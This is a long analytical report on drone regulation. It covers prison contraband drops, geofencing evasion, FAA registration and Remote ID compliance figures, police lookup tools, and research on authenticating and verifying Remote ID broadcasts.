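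American federal prisons reported 23 drone incidents in 2018 and 479 in 2024, according to Fox News' *U.S. prisons battle evolving drone technology used to smuggle contraband to inmates*. The increase is probably real, but its size is doubtful because the early counts were poor. According to The Washington Times (2020), the Justice Department's inspector general found that the prison bureau was not tracking incidents properly and thought the true number for 2019 was much higher than the 57 recorded. CJTEC's *Contraband and Drones in Correctional Facilities* raises the same doubt about the official total of 130 for 2015 to 2019.

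South Carolina comes closest to counting deliveries. Corrections1 gives official figures of at least 250 drone drops in 2024 and 254 in 2025. The state's prisons director believes the true number could be well over 300, because staff keep finding crashed drones in the woods outside. Fox News reports that an earlier count, of incursions, rose from 69 in 2019 to 262 in 2022. If incursions and drops are roughly comparable, the problem seems to have grown quickly and then levelled off.

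The counts for 2024 and 2025 also offer a rough test of geofencing, because DJI removed its American flight blocks, including those over prisons, between the two counts. If the blocks had been stopping many smugglers, deliveries should have jumped in 2025, but South Carolina recorded only four more. Smugglers had probably been getting around the blocks already. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one state with an incomplete count, and the totals don't show which makes of drone the smugglers flew or whether anyone had altered the software.

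### How common is evasion among civilians?

Civilians can get around built-in limits, but nobody has measured how many do. The boldest estimate concerns Washington, where detection equipment picked up hundreds of drone flights in closed airspace. A government contractor told Politico that every DJI drone seen there "has been hacked or manipulated", reasoning that an unaltered one would not fly in those zones (Nerozzi, 2022, *Lawmakers concerned about Chinese drones in restricted spaces around Capitol*).

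DroneDJ found this hard to believe, and asked why so many people would bother altering a DJI drone when other brands would fly there anyway. Some owners might also have been flying with old software and an old map. The contractor seems to have inferred the tampering from where the drones were, without examining any of them.

Researchers from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University set up an AeroScope receiver at Daytona Beach, Florida, for 13 days in May 2018 and detected 192 flights. Werfelman (2018), in *On the Lookout*, reports that 6.3 percent of them, or about 12, were in restricted zones, where DJI's software should have prevented flight unless the company had issued an unlock code. The study's lead author, Ryan Wallace, told AOPA that the team did not yet know how these flights had happened.

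The tampering rate could exceed even 6.3 percent, because AeroScope could not detect drones whose owners had switched off the identification signal. Drones recovered by police and prison staff would make a better sample. They are collected regularly, and a technician could check each one for altered software, but no agency appears to have published the results of such checks.

### Does easy evasion make a limit worthless?

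In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015) compared DJI's no-fly zones to digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that publishers put on films and music. He predicted that the zones would "fail in all the ways that DRM fails". Such locks fail because one skilled person can break them and share the result with everyone else.

The first reader to comment replied that the zones were meant to keep users from unknowingly breaking the law, not to stop malicious users. DJI's head of European policy similarly told Vice that the safety systems were for "the average responsible person".

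The comparison with films is also inexact. Once somebody has unlocked a film, other people only have to download it, whereas each drone owner has to alter a drone, risk a malfunction and give up the warranty. But altering a drone takes less effort as tools improve, which strengthens Schneier's argument.

The best evidence for the reply comes from another AeroScope study, in Tampa. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) analysed 258 detections over 19 days and found 93 potential rule violations. In 47 cases the drone was above the legal ceiling of 400 feet, which DJI's software did not enforce. No detected drone exceeded the 1,640-foot limit that the software did enforce, though one reached 1,606 feet.

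Later work from Embry-Riddle, *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*, reports that only 19 of 271 detected flights matched an authorisation, so many operators also seem not to seek approval. Anyone with the right receiver could identify these drones, which suggests carelessness more than a plan to avoid detection, although many operators probably did not know the signal existed.

At Daytona Beach, more than 85 percent of flights were in zones that only gave a warning, and far fewer were in zones that restricted flight. The researchers concluded that geofencing did little to deter operators unless it restricted them. Part of the difference may be because the strictest zones covered much less ground. All these studies also missed drones with the signal switched off, so they show that many operators are careless but not how many are determined to evade the limits.

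Even a few operators who evade the limits can cause the gravest harms. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports two extremist plots involving drones that American police stopped in two years, and seven arrests in Australia over a plan to use a drone carrying explosives.

Another reader of Schneier's post argued that a block at least removes the excuse of an accident, because anyone who gets past it must have meant to. But the Washington case shows the weakness of treating every such flight as hostile, since officials there did not believe the drones were connected to foreign governments or to attempts to breach the Capitol's security.

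People are also more likely to look for a way around a limit if it often stops them wrongly. A pilot with permission to fly has a good reason to buy altered software if the map is wrong, and the altered drone will then ignore the correct zones too. In October 2018, after advice from AOPA and an airport association, DJI announced it was replacing some of its circular zones with shapes that followed runway approaches more closely. This may have reduced demand for altered software, but DJI published no figures showing whether it did.

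## How many owners comply with registration and Remote ID?

Owners can avoid registration and Remote ID without altering any software, simply by ignoring the rules. Nobody knows how many American owners do this, because the FAA counts only those who register. The most useful figures date from April 2025, a year after the FAA began fully enforcing Remote ID. About 40 percent of registrations then listed Remote ID equipment, a share that excludes owners who never registered.

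### How hobbyist registration began, lapsed and returned

The FAA issued its registration rule on 16 December 2015, just before many Americans received drones for Christmas. The agency's paper system could not have handled that many applications, so it opened a website five days later. Owners had to give their name, postal address and email address, and mark their registration number on the drone. The $5 fee was the same as the FAA had charged for crewed aircraft of any size since 1966.

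The agency wanted to be able to trace a drone to its owner after an incident. It also wanted to reach people who had never studied aviation. It emails registered owners to warn them away from wildfires and major sporting events, so unregistered owners miss these warnings.

John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in court. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". On 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that registration was such a rule, and struck it down for hobbyists. Congress restored it that December in a defence bill, so hobbyists had no duty to register for about seven months. Even so, the register held a million drones by January 2018, 878,000 of them belonging to hobbyists, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, though some of those owners had probably signed up before the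 ruling and stopped flying.

### What the FAA's count leaves out

In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the register by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit organisation that advises government. The academy's panel reported in 2020 that no FAA office was responsible for tracking compliance. The FAA sent the review to Congress the following year with its own replies, in which it said that it followed registrations closely and that "each sUAS registration is an act of compliance". (An sUAS is a small unmanned aircraft system, meaning a drone and its controls.)

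This measure is flawed because registrations can rise while compliance falls. Suppose owners have registered 800,000 of the country's 1 million drones one year, and 900,000 of 1.5 million a few years later. The FAA's figure would rise by an eighth, but compliance would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

The academy's panel tried to estimate the number of unregistered drones from the FAA's forecasts. In February 2020, about 1.1 million hobbyists were registered. FAA forecasters believed that hobbyists owned 40 percent more drones than that, or 440,000 more. They attributed half of the excess to people with several drones, since one registration covers them all, and 25 to 50 percent to people who had not registered. That makes 110,000 to 220,000 unregistered drones, or roughly 6 to 11 percent of the panel's total of 1.94 million.

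The estimate is weak at every step. Manufacturers would not disclose how many drones they sold, so the FAA relied on trade and hobby groups, one of which had surveyed only its own members. Up to a quarter of the excess is unexplained. The FAA also assumed that every commercial operator had registered, which the panel doubted. The agency had estimated sales of more than 600,000 commercial drones in 2016 alone, yet the register held only about 400,000 in early 2020. Some of the drones sold may never have flown, but the panel thought the true number of unregistered drones was probably above its range.

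The FAA's newer estimates of the fleet can't supply the missing denominator either. In its 2026 forecast, the FAA defines an active recreational drone as one whose owner held a valid registration during the year. It calculates the fleet by multiplying the number of registered hobbyists by the number of drones that hobbyists report owning in a survey. Even its high estimate counts only people who registered at some point, so dividing registrations by any of these totals wouldn't show what share of owners comply.

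It is also unclear how the published figure of 1.55 million drones was calculated. About 323,000 hobbyists were on the register in 2025. Multiplying that by the forecast's average of three drones each within the regulated weights gives about 970,000. A different average in the same document, 4.9 drones per person, would give a total close to the published figure.

### A register that shrinks for several reasons

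The trend is difficult to read because the FAA has changed what it counts. In January 2021 the agency put the number of registered owners at more than two million. The aviation lawyer Rupprecht (2021) pointed out in *American drone registration decline* that the published total then fell by more than half. He believed that the FAA had switched from publishing every registration ever made to publishing only current ones, and he called the earlier practice dishonest. The change made the figures more useful, but totals from before and after it are not comparable.

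Later figures show hobbyists leaving the register and businesses joining it. In March 2022 the FAA counted 529,820 recreational and 321,370 commercial registrations, according to DroneXL (2022). The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334 and 453,635 for November 2025, a fall of 30 percent and a rise of 41 percent. The agency's forecasters use lower figures for the end of 2025, about 323,000 and 424,516. The recreational register was shrinking by only about 2,900 a month, too slowly to explain the gap, so the two offices presumably define a registration differently.

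The FAA suggests that less active hobbyists are giving up, including people who took up drones during the pandemic. That is plausible, because new recreational registrations fell from 6,053 a month in 2023 to 4,782 in 2025. But a registration lasts three years, and when one expires, the register doesn't show whether the owner has stopped flying, switched to a drone under 250 grams, or kept flying a heavier one, which is the only one of the three that breaks the rules.

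Many owners who fail to register have probably never heard of the requirement. The academy's panel found that very few manufacturers mentioned it on the box or on an insert, and that some online sellers did not mention it. Federal law already required manufacturers to include a safety statement with each drone, but the FAA had not enforced that requirement. The agency had once considered making shops register buyers at the time of sale, but dropped the idea after manufacturers and retailers objected to the burden.

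The panel also asked the FAA to consider software locks, which would keep a new drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that they had registered and passed the safety test. The FAA disagreed, saying it could not impose locks without a new regulation and had not decided whether to write one. It also declined to publish compliance trends until Remote ID was in place, because it expected Remote ID to be a much better way to find people who had not complied.

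### What the Remote ID rule requires

Congress told the FAA in 2016 to develop standards for identifying drones remotely, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. The agency proposed a rule at the end of 2019, received more than 53,000 comments and published the final version in January 2021. It gives the owner of a drone that needs registration three ways to comply:

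- Fly a drone with Remote ID built in, which the FAA calls standard Remote ID. It broadcasts at least once a second, includes the drone's height and speed, and gives the controller's position as the operator's.
- Attach a broadcast module to a drone built without Remote ID. The module sends the take-off point instead of the controller's position, and the operator has to keep the drone in sight.
- Fly without Remote ID inside an FAA-recognised identification area, usually a model aircraft club's field. There were 2,655 of these by the end of 2025.

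Under either of the first two options, the owner must also add the drone or module's serial number to the registration. A hobbyist can move one module between several drones.

The FAA's original proposal would have collected far more data. As Defense Daily reported, most drones would have had to broadcast their details by radio while also sending them over the internet to a service provider. An operator who lost the connection would have had to land as soon as possible. The FAA dropped the internet requirement after strong public opposition and because of technical difficulties. It argued that a broadcast was cheaper, simpler and less exposed to outages or attack. But as ASSURE points out in its traffic study, a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is nearby. The internet requirement would have given the FAA a log of flights, though only by operators who complied.

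Opponents of Remote ID also went to court. Tyler Brennan, the owner of the drone-racing shop RaceDayQuads, argued that the rule amounted to constant, warrantless surveillance. In July 2022, in *Brennan v. Dickson*, the same appeals court that had struck down hobbyist registration upheld Remote ID. It reasoned that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone or its operator while they fly it in the open. The court left room for later challenges to how police use the data in a particular case.

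Manufacturers had to comply before owners did, and FLYING reports that the vast majority of drones made since September 2022 have Remote ID hardware. Owners had until 16 September 2023. Four days before the deadline, the FAA announced a six-month delay in enforcement because add-on modules were scarce and it had not finished processing clubs' applications for recognised sites. Full enforcement began on 16 March 2024. ASSURE's researchers thought the postponement might encourage owners to delay further, since those who missed the first deadline had not been penalised.

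### What the April 2025 figures measure

The best adoption figures appear in ASSURE's A50 study, which also found drones in closed airspace over Indianapolis. FAA officials supplied these figures from the registration database, not the study's sensors, on 18 April 2025, thirteen months into full enforcement. The last row of the table adds the two groups together.

| Registrations | Total | Listing Remote ID equipment | Share | Built in | Module |
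|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50.03% | 81.26% | 18.74% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 30.51% | 76.18% | 23.82% |
| Combined | 871,264 | 346,831 | 39.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |

The last two columns divide up the registrations that listed equipment. The commercial and recreational shares show how many registrations had a Remote ID serial number on file. DroneLife misread them as the proportion of drones "actually broadcasting" during the study, which could be higher or lower.

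The true share could be higher because some owners may fly a new drone that broadcasts automatically but not think to add its serial number to an old registration. ASSURE's researchers considered this highly likely, since most of the drones they detected were recent models with Remote ID built in. Some of the remaining registrations belong to people who break no rule because they fly only at recognised sites or no longer fly.

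Actual compliance could also be lower. A hobbyist with five drones and one module has a Remote ID serial number on file, but may be flying four of the drones without a signal. Owners can also have a module and not use it. The figures also exclude people who never registered, who seem unlikely to have bought a module.

The missing serial numbers matter even if the drones are broadcasting. According to GAO, the FAA had developed a lookup interface for police by January 2026, but it can find only identifiers that owners have filed.

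### Why the sensors cannot fill the gap

Because the A50 sensors could receive only Remote ID, the study could not check the database against real flights. Every drone the sensors detected was transmitting Remote ID, so the whole sample complied in that respect.

The sensors also picked up drones that the rule may not cover. On 15 February 2024 they recorded a DJI Mini 3 striking the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. That model weighs about 249 grams, so a hobbyist would not have needed Remote ID to fly it, but it was broadcasting anyway. Unmanned Airspace reports that the similarly light Mini 4 Pro was the most commonly detected drone in the A83 data, with 19 percent of the total. Detections therefore include many owners who had no duty to broadcast and exclude everyone who broke the rule by not broadcasting.

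The A50 sensors detected 24 drones in December 2023 and 436 in August 2024, five months after the March deadline. But the team was still installing sensors during that period, people fly more in summer, and the researchers warned that they could not tell how much of the apparent growth came from owners adopting Remote ID. They had also placed their seven sensors where they could get access, which ruled out the largest airports, so the results do not represent the country.

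To measure compliance in the air, researchers would need a second kind of sensor at the same site as the Remote ID receiver, such as radar or a receiver that detects the link between controller and drone. They could then count the drones that the second sensor detected and the Remote ID receiver did not. A83, the larger study, uses additional sensors, but ASSURE says they collect only Remote ID and crewed aircraft's ADS-B signals, so it will also miss drones that don't broadcast Remote ID.

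The closest thing to a newer adoption figure is an indirect one from the FAA, which reports that hobbyists had an average of 1.26 aircraft each on file in 2025, up from 0.97 in 2024. The FAA takes this as a sign that the remaining hobbyists are buying more drones, but they may be adding ones they already owned, as the Remote ID rule requires. The average also doesn't show how many people have listed nothing. Fewer than a third of hobbyists in an April 2025 database had listed any Remote ID equipment, so a minority with several drones was probably pulling up the 2024 average.

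### A check of the paperwork for large drones

In December 2025, Rupprecht, the lawyer who had questioned the FAA's totals in 2021, checked the agency's separate registry for aircraft with tail numbers. That registry includes drones over 55 pounds (25 kilograms), many of which spray crops. He found 7,459 aircraft made by DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos, four manufacturers whose drones he deals with daily.

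He judged compliance by serial number, since a Remote ID serial number begins with a code for its manufacturer, such as 1581F for DJI. Rupprecht Law reports that 4,630 of the aircraft had serial numbers that did not match their manufacturer's code for built-in Remote ID. Of those, 18 matched the code of a company that makes broadcast modules. The remaining 4,612 aircraft, or 61.83 percent of the total, appeared not to comply.

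Rupprecht thinks many of the operators unknowingly register the number stamped on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number the rule requires, because they assume the manufacturer has taken care of everything. This explanation limits what his result can show, since his analysis counts a drone with working Remote ID and the wrong number on its form as non-compliant, even though it broadcasts on every flight. He also examined paperwork for only one registry and four manufacturers that he chose from memory, so his result doesn't directly measure compliance among the hundreds of thousands of smaller drones in the FAA's main database.

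Rupprecht's data don't fully support his conclusion that leaving compliance to the operator results in a rate below 1 percent. The 18 modules are 0.39 percent of the 4,630 aircraft without a matching number, but an unknown share of those aircraft needed only a corrected form. The EA Vision drones are a clearer case because he could find no declaration to the FAA that they had built-in Remote ID, which means their operators would have needed modules.

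### Compliance at the factory and compliance by the owner

The national figures show the same pattern as Rupprecht's, though less dramatically. In April 2025, about 275,000 registrations listed built-in Remote ID. Of the roughly 596,000 that did not, about 72,000 (12 percent) listed a module. Some of the others needed no module, for the reasons already given, but owners who had to buy and fit one seem to have complied much less often than the rule intended.

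Someone who buys a new drone with built-in Remote ID complies with the broadcasting rule by switching it on. The only other step is to enter the serial number, which many buyers seem to miss. The owner of an older drone has to learn about the rule, find and buy a compatible module, attach it and update the registration, and the only benefit is staying legal.

An owner can buy a new drone in good faith and still break the Remote ID rule if the manufacturer implemented the standard badly. SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking data, examined seven manufacturers shortly before the March 2024 deadline. ASDNews (2024) reports that only Skydio had implemented the standard properly. DJI had minor issues, Parrot needed improvement and Autel had major flaws. SkySafe rated SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec as not compliant, and detected no Remote ID signal from an EXO drone. SkySafe has a commercial interest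 in better signals, and the results are more than two years old.

These failures are still easier to correct than individual owners'. The FAA can audit a manufacturer, and because DJI dominates the market, one DJI software update could fix a fault in most of the signals police receive. Rupprecht applies the same reasoning to spraying drones. He wants the FAA to withhold approval from any model until its manufacturer has declared built-in Remote ID, which would replace thousands of checks on operators with one check per model.

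Compliance should also improve over time, because each old drone that an owner replaces is one fewer that needs a module. ASSURE found that most drones appeared in its data during only one calendar month, and suspected that owners soon replace or abandon them. The evidence is weak, since a drone would also have disappeared from the data if its owner had started flying it a few miles away.

### How Europe and Britain divide the work

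European regulators require more of manufacturers and less of people with older drones than American regulators do. Their registration rules also cover more of the lightest drones, because a camera can bring a drone under the rules at any weight. A DJI Mini that an American hobbyist can fly without registering needs a registered operator in the EU. China goes further and requires real-name registration for all civil drones.

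| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration began | December 2015 | December 2020 | November 2019 |
| Hobbyists who must register | Owners of drones of 250 g or more | Operators of drones of 250 g or more, or with a camera, except toys | Operators of drones of 250 g or more, or of 100 g or more with a camera |
| Remote ID in force | March 2024 | January 2024 | January 2026 for most new class-marked models |
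| Older drones | Module, or a recognised site | No module needed for low-risk flights, but heavier models must stay well away from people | Remote ID from January 2028 for camera drones of 100 g or more |

The EU's system depends on class marks, labels that manufacturers put on drones to show that they meet a set of technical standards. Drones in most classes above the lightest must have Remote ID built in, and the operator has to enter a registration number for the drone to broadcast. Unlike an American drone's serial number, this number identifies the operator directly, but only if the operator enters the right one.

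The number of registered operators doesn't show what share of owners comply in Europe either. Switzerland's register grew rapidly in 2024, but the growth may have come from new pilots or from existing ones who had finally signed up. Britain's Remote ID rules for new models are less than a year old. From 2028, British owners of older camera drones will also have to comply, as American owners did in 2024, but with more notice and a lower weight threshold.

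## Can police find an operator from a Remote ID signal?

Police can sometimes find a drone's operator from a Remote ID signal, because most newer drones broadcast the position of the controller. But a receiver has to be close enough to pick up the signal, and an officer has to arrive before the operator leaves. Identifying the owner can take much longer than the flight, and the receiver cannot verify the message.

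Suppose a hobbyist launches a drone near a stadium on match day, when the airspace is closed. For police to find the operator in time, the drone must broadcast its identifier and position, a receiver within range must pick up the message, an officer must read the serial number, the FAA must match it to an owner, and someone must reach the operator before the drone lands. If each of these five steps worked 80 percent of the time, a figure chosen for illustration, and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed 33 percent of the time. If police went straight to the controller's position and identified the owner later, they would need one fewer step, and the success rate would rise to 41 percent.

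### What the drone sends

Police can't use Remote ID to find an operator if the drone isn't broadcasting a signal. Only about 40 percent of American drone registrations listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025, although the share of drones that broadcast could be higher or lower.

ASSURE notes that if the hobbyist's drone has Remote ID built in, the controller's position must be accurate to within 100 feet (30 metres). That is enough to direct an officer to the right part of a car park. With a broadcast module, police get the take-off point instead, and the hobbyist may have walked away from it. Owners can also move a module between drones, so its serial number doesn't tell police which model to look for.

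Remote ID messages travel over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so the FAA expected ordinary phones and tablets to be able to receive them. That helps an officer who already suspects a drone is nearby, but a city needs fixed receivers to detect drones that nobody has reported.

### How far the signal carries

The best field data on range come from ASSURE's A50 study in Indiana and Florida. Its sensors received about 53 percent of their messages from drones within half a mile, two-thirds from within one mile (1.6 kilometres), and more than 99.5 percent from within ten miles.

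These figures cover only the messages the sensors received. The researchers did not test detection by flying a drone at known distances. Even so, the drop with distance is steep. If drones were spread evenly around a sensor that detected all of them out to ten miles, only 1 percent of messages would come from the nearest mile, because a one-mile circle has a hundredth of the area of a ten-mile one. Drones may have clustered near the sensors, but the signal probably also becomes much harder to receive with distance.

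Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the sensors, gives a more optimistic estimate of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and suburbs and 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres) in the countryside. Weather, terrain and interference can affect the range. The range also depends on the drone. The FAA's rules set no minimum range or transmitting power, and ASSURE noticed wide differences between manufacturers.

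Add-on modules have the same weakness. Embry-Riddle's *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* tested several commercial modules and found that their signals dropped out well short of the advertised distances. All of the modules met the industry standard, but those that transmitted near its minimum power did noticeably worse than more powerful ones. An owner can therefore install a legal module correctly and still be hard to detect.

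Range has a large effect on cost. Receivers cover flat ground most efficiently when each stands at the centre of a hexagon that just fits inside its circle of reception. The area of that hexagon is about 2.6 times the square of the range, which gives these totals for a city of 300 square miles (777 square kilometres):

| Reliable range | Area per receiver | Receivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 2.6 square miles | 116 |
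| 3.45 miles (Pierce's estimate for towns) | 31 square miles | 10 |
| 10 miles | 260 square miles | 2, by area alone |

A real city would need more receivers, because its outline doesn't divide neatly into hexagons and its buildings block signals. A stadium needs far fewer, so Remote ID is more practical for guarding particular sites than for watching a whole city. The United States has no combined network of receivers, and ASSURE considers this an obstacle to holding operators accountable.

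Police also need to know which detection equipment they can lawfully use. The Justice Department has clarified which technologies comply with surveillance law, according to *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026).

### Matching the number to an owner

When Remote ID became mandatory, most police were not ready to use it. For GAO's *Drones* (2024), auditors interviewed federal officials and 23 police and drone-industry groups. State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation, and said the FAA had sent them nothing on the subject. FAA officials said they had focused on getting manufacturers to comply. The sample was small and not representative, but GAO chose many of the groups because they sat on FAA advisory committees, so an ordinary police department probably knew even less.

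Police also had no direct way to look up a serial number. The FAA keeps owners' details private, so an officer had to send the number to one of its law enforcement liaison agents. The FAA had 25 of these agents for the whole country in January 2024, and they also helped investigate drug smuggling by air. They could not answer in real time and typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said going through an agent would significantly delay their response. Officials at one large city force had expected direct access once operators had to comply with the Remote ID rule.

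The FAA was building an interface to its registration database, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was working on an app that would let police use it. The two agencies had no coordinated plan. The FAA could not start testing the interface because it had no app to connect it to, and DHS had no planning documents for the app.

The FAA has since delivered its part, a lookup tool called DiSCVR. It connects Remote ID broadcasts with registration and airspace permission records (McNabb, 2026, *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight*). Authorised users can enter a serial or registration number, or search for flight permissions by place and date. The FAA demonstrated police access at a conference in Virginia in March 2026. GAO has closed its recommendations on the interface and on guidance for police.

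The rest of the plan is less complete. In March 2025, DHS told GAO that it expected to finish its app by the end of August. GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and still lists the recommendation as open. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, decided not to take part in the interface and has no direct access to the FAA's drone records.

Most police still get DiSCVR's information indirectly. According to the FAA, they ask a liaison agent or a DHS partner such as a fusion centre, an office where federal and local agencies share intelligence. Some can search for themselves through a DHS online mapping service once they are approved. Under the FAA's *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process*, officers request an account, join a group through a DHS sponsor, receive a role from that sponsor and accept the data rules. A large force can complete these steps long before match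 day, but a small department that deals with a few drones a year has less reason to apply. The FAA doesn't say how many agencies have direct access or how long indirect requests now take.

Even an instant search can find nothing, because the owner may not have filed the serial number or, if the drone is very light, may not have had to register it. The FAA warns that a missing record does not prove a flight illegal. It presents DiSCVR mainly as a way to rule out lawful flights. Police at the stadium, for example, could rule out a broadcaster's authorised drone and concentrate on the other one. For an enforcement case, police still have to ask a liaison agent for records.

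### Reaching the operator before the drone lands

ASSURE found that flights typically lasted less than 35 minutes, which leaves police little time to intervene. Suppose a receiver picks up the stadium drone one minute after take-off, control-room staff take four minutes to notice the alert and send a car, and the car takes ten minutes to get through traffic. If the flight lasts 18 minutes, the officer has three minutes left to find the operator. If the staff take five minutes longer, the drone lands before the car arrives.

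Officers already posted outside the stadium could walk to the car park much sooner. Justice Department and DHS officials told GAO that they knew how to use Remote ID to track operators at a major sporting event. Finding the operator of an unexpected flight over a suburb is harder, because police may have no receiver or patrol nearby.

If the hobbyist has left, police can still get the drone's serial number and the operator's last reported position from a receiver that stored the drone's messages. Even a reply from the FAA two days later can then help identify the owner, provided the owner registered that serial number.

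An officer who arrives in time can ask for proof of registration and enforce local laws. New York City, for instance, bans take-offs outside designated places except in an emergency. For breaches of aviation rules, police send the FAA an electronic report and tell the operator to expect contact from the agency, according to the FAA's *Understanding Your Authority*.

### Why a receiver cannot tell a true message from a false one

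The basic Remote ID message contains no proof of who sent it. A receiver can read the serial number and position, but anyone could have written them. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) explain in *TBRD* that FAA rules do not require authentication, a check that a message comes from the device it names.

A false message could send police to the wrong car park, make a smuggler's drone look legal or implicate an owner who was at home. DiSCVR cannot prevent this, because it only looks up the number that police enter. A match gives an officer a lead but does not prove that the owner was flying the drone.

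*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) calls Remote ID "highly unsecured", but neither it nor Veara and colleagues report how many false messages are sent in everyday use. Careless operators have no reason to send them, and someone trying to avoid being found can more easily send nothing. False messages are most dangerous where guards leave a drone alone because its signal looks valid. Sensors that don't need the drone's cooperation can provide an independent check.

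DJI told The Verge in April 2022 that its older identification signal, which its AeroScope receivers picked up, was encrypted. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed that this was wrong for one drone model, and Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, confirmed that the signal was unencrypted in both of the radio systems that DJI's newer drones used. People with suitable radio equipment could therefore read it without buying an AeroScope.

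AeroScope also recorded a code that linked a drone to its buyer's DJI account. Bender notes that DJI could use this code to find the buyer's name and email address, and might give them to police on request. Police might therefore have been able to identify the buyer even if the owner had not registered with the government.

### Proving who sent the message

One remedy is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The industry standard for Remote ID already includes an optional signature, although the person checking it needs an internet connection. Signing can also be slow on a cheap processor. Veara and colleagues tested a type of chip common in add-on modules and found that it took 1.2 seconds to produce one signature, but a drone has to send a Remote ID message every second.

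Their alternative, TBRD, gives the drone a new secret key for each second of the flight:

1. Before take-off, the operator's phone creates a chain of keys. It calculates each key from the one that follows it, using a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The phone loads the keys onto the drone and sends the chain's starting value to a trusted server.
2. Each second, the drone uses the current key to calculate a short code from its message, and broadcasts the two together.
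3. One second later, the drone reveals that key. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, the message came from someone who held the key while it was still secret.
4. The receiver follows the chain back to its starting value and checks with the server that this value belongs to that drone and that flight.

In symbols, K(i−1) = H(K(i)), where H is the one-way function. Someone who learns the fifth key can calculate the fourth but not the sixth, so the keys already revealed don't help anyone forge the next message. A 20-minute flight needs about 1,200 keys. If the drone flies longer than the operator planned, it runs out of keys and goes back to sending unauthenticated messages.

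On the same chip, TBRD's code took 10 milliseconds to calculate. TBRD added 68 bytes to each message, about half the 139 bytes of the signature alone. The comparison probably overstates TBRD's advantage, because the researchers chose an unusually strong signature to match its level of security, and weaker signatures are faster.

The researchers also simulated four drones that used Remote ID to avoid one another. When five false drones appeared in the Remote ID messages, all four changed course. With TBRD, they ignored ten false drones and stayed on course.

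The receiver has to wait a second before it can trust a message. The delay matters to drones trying to avoid a collision, but not to an officer who is ten minutes away. A bigger obstacle is that operators would have to send details of every flight to a server. The FAA dropped a more demanding internet requirement after public opposition, and TBRD would bring part of it back. Unless the FAA made authentication compulsory, police would also keep receiving unauthenticated messages from legal flights.

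### Checking where the drone is

Authentication does not show that a position is correct. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, point out that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. They propose comparing the claimed position with the strength of the signal at several receivers. Their model of how a signal weakens is:

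strength = β − 10γ log₁₀(distance) + noise

Here β depends mainly on the drone's transmitting power, and γ on how quickly the signal fades in its surroundings. The police know neither, and Remote ID messages do not include the transmitting power. They can still compare the signal strengths at different receivers. If the drone is at the position it broadcasts, the receivers nearest that position should get the strongest signals, and the differences should fit the formula.

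The researchers simulated six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres. When a drone misreported its position by 200 metres, their test caught it 67 percent of the time after 20 seconds of messages, and it falsely flagged about one honest drone in 1,000. Even a test given the direction of the error in advance could have caught no more than 85 percent.

Larger position errors are not always easier to catch. If a drone claims to be many kilometres away, its claimed distances from all six receivers are nearly equal, and suitable values of β and γ can explain most of the readings. In the worst direction, no test of this kind could catch 90 percent of false positions from 20 seconds of messages at the same false-alarm rate, however large the error. Knowing the transmitting power would make the evidence in that direction about nine times stronger. Remote ID messages could include the power,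 but police would need a reason to trust that figure too, such as certification of the transmitter.

The method also needs many receivers. With only three, it can never fully verify a hovering drone. In the city example, a drone would often be in range of only one of the 116 receivers, so checking positions across the whole city would take several times as many. All these results come from simulations in which the drone's transmitting power stays constant, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in the field.

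### Should everyone nearby be able to find the operator?

The open message that leads an officer to the hobbyist can also lead anyone else in range there. A neighbour angry about the noise or a thief who wants the drone can't look up the owner's name in the FAA's register, but can use a phone to find the person holding the controller. The 2022 court ruling that upheld Remote ID concerned government searches, so it doesn't settle whether strangers should be able to see where an operator is standing.

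The main argument for an open signal is that any officer can receive it without special permission. Encrypting the operator's position would hide it from strangers, but every police force would then need a way to decrypt it. Police have already waited years for direct access to the register, and many still don't have it. Veara and colleagues add that encryption makes a system more complex and can make equipment from different manufacturers less compatible.

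A milder remedy is to replace the serial number with a temporary identifier, called a session ID. GAO notes that operators of drones with built-in Remote ID may be able to choose this in future. A neighbour could then no longer use the number to recognise the same drone on different days, but the FAA could still match the session ID to an owner for police. CAPSID, a 2024 proposal that Veara and colleagues discuss, combines session IDs with certificates that authenticate the messages. But a session ID does not hide the operator's position, which is what a thief would use.

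Dickerson and colleagues cite another scheme that obscures the location a drone discloses. Unless police can recover the exact position, they see the same imprecise location as everyone else. If the hobbyist's drone gave the controller's position to within 500 metres instead of 30, officers would have to search an area more than 250 times as large, probably including the stadium and its crowd.

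## What do drone detection and interception achieve, and what do they cost?

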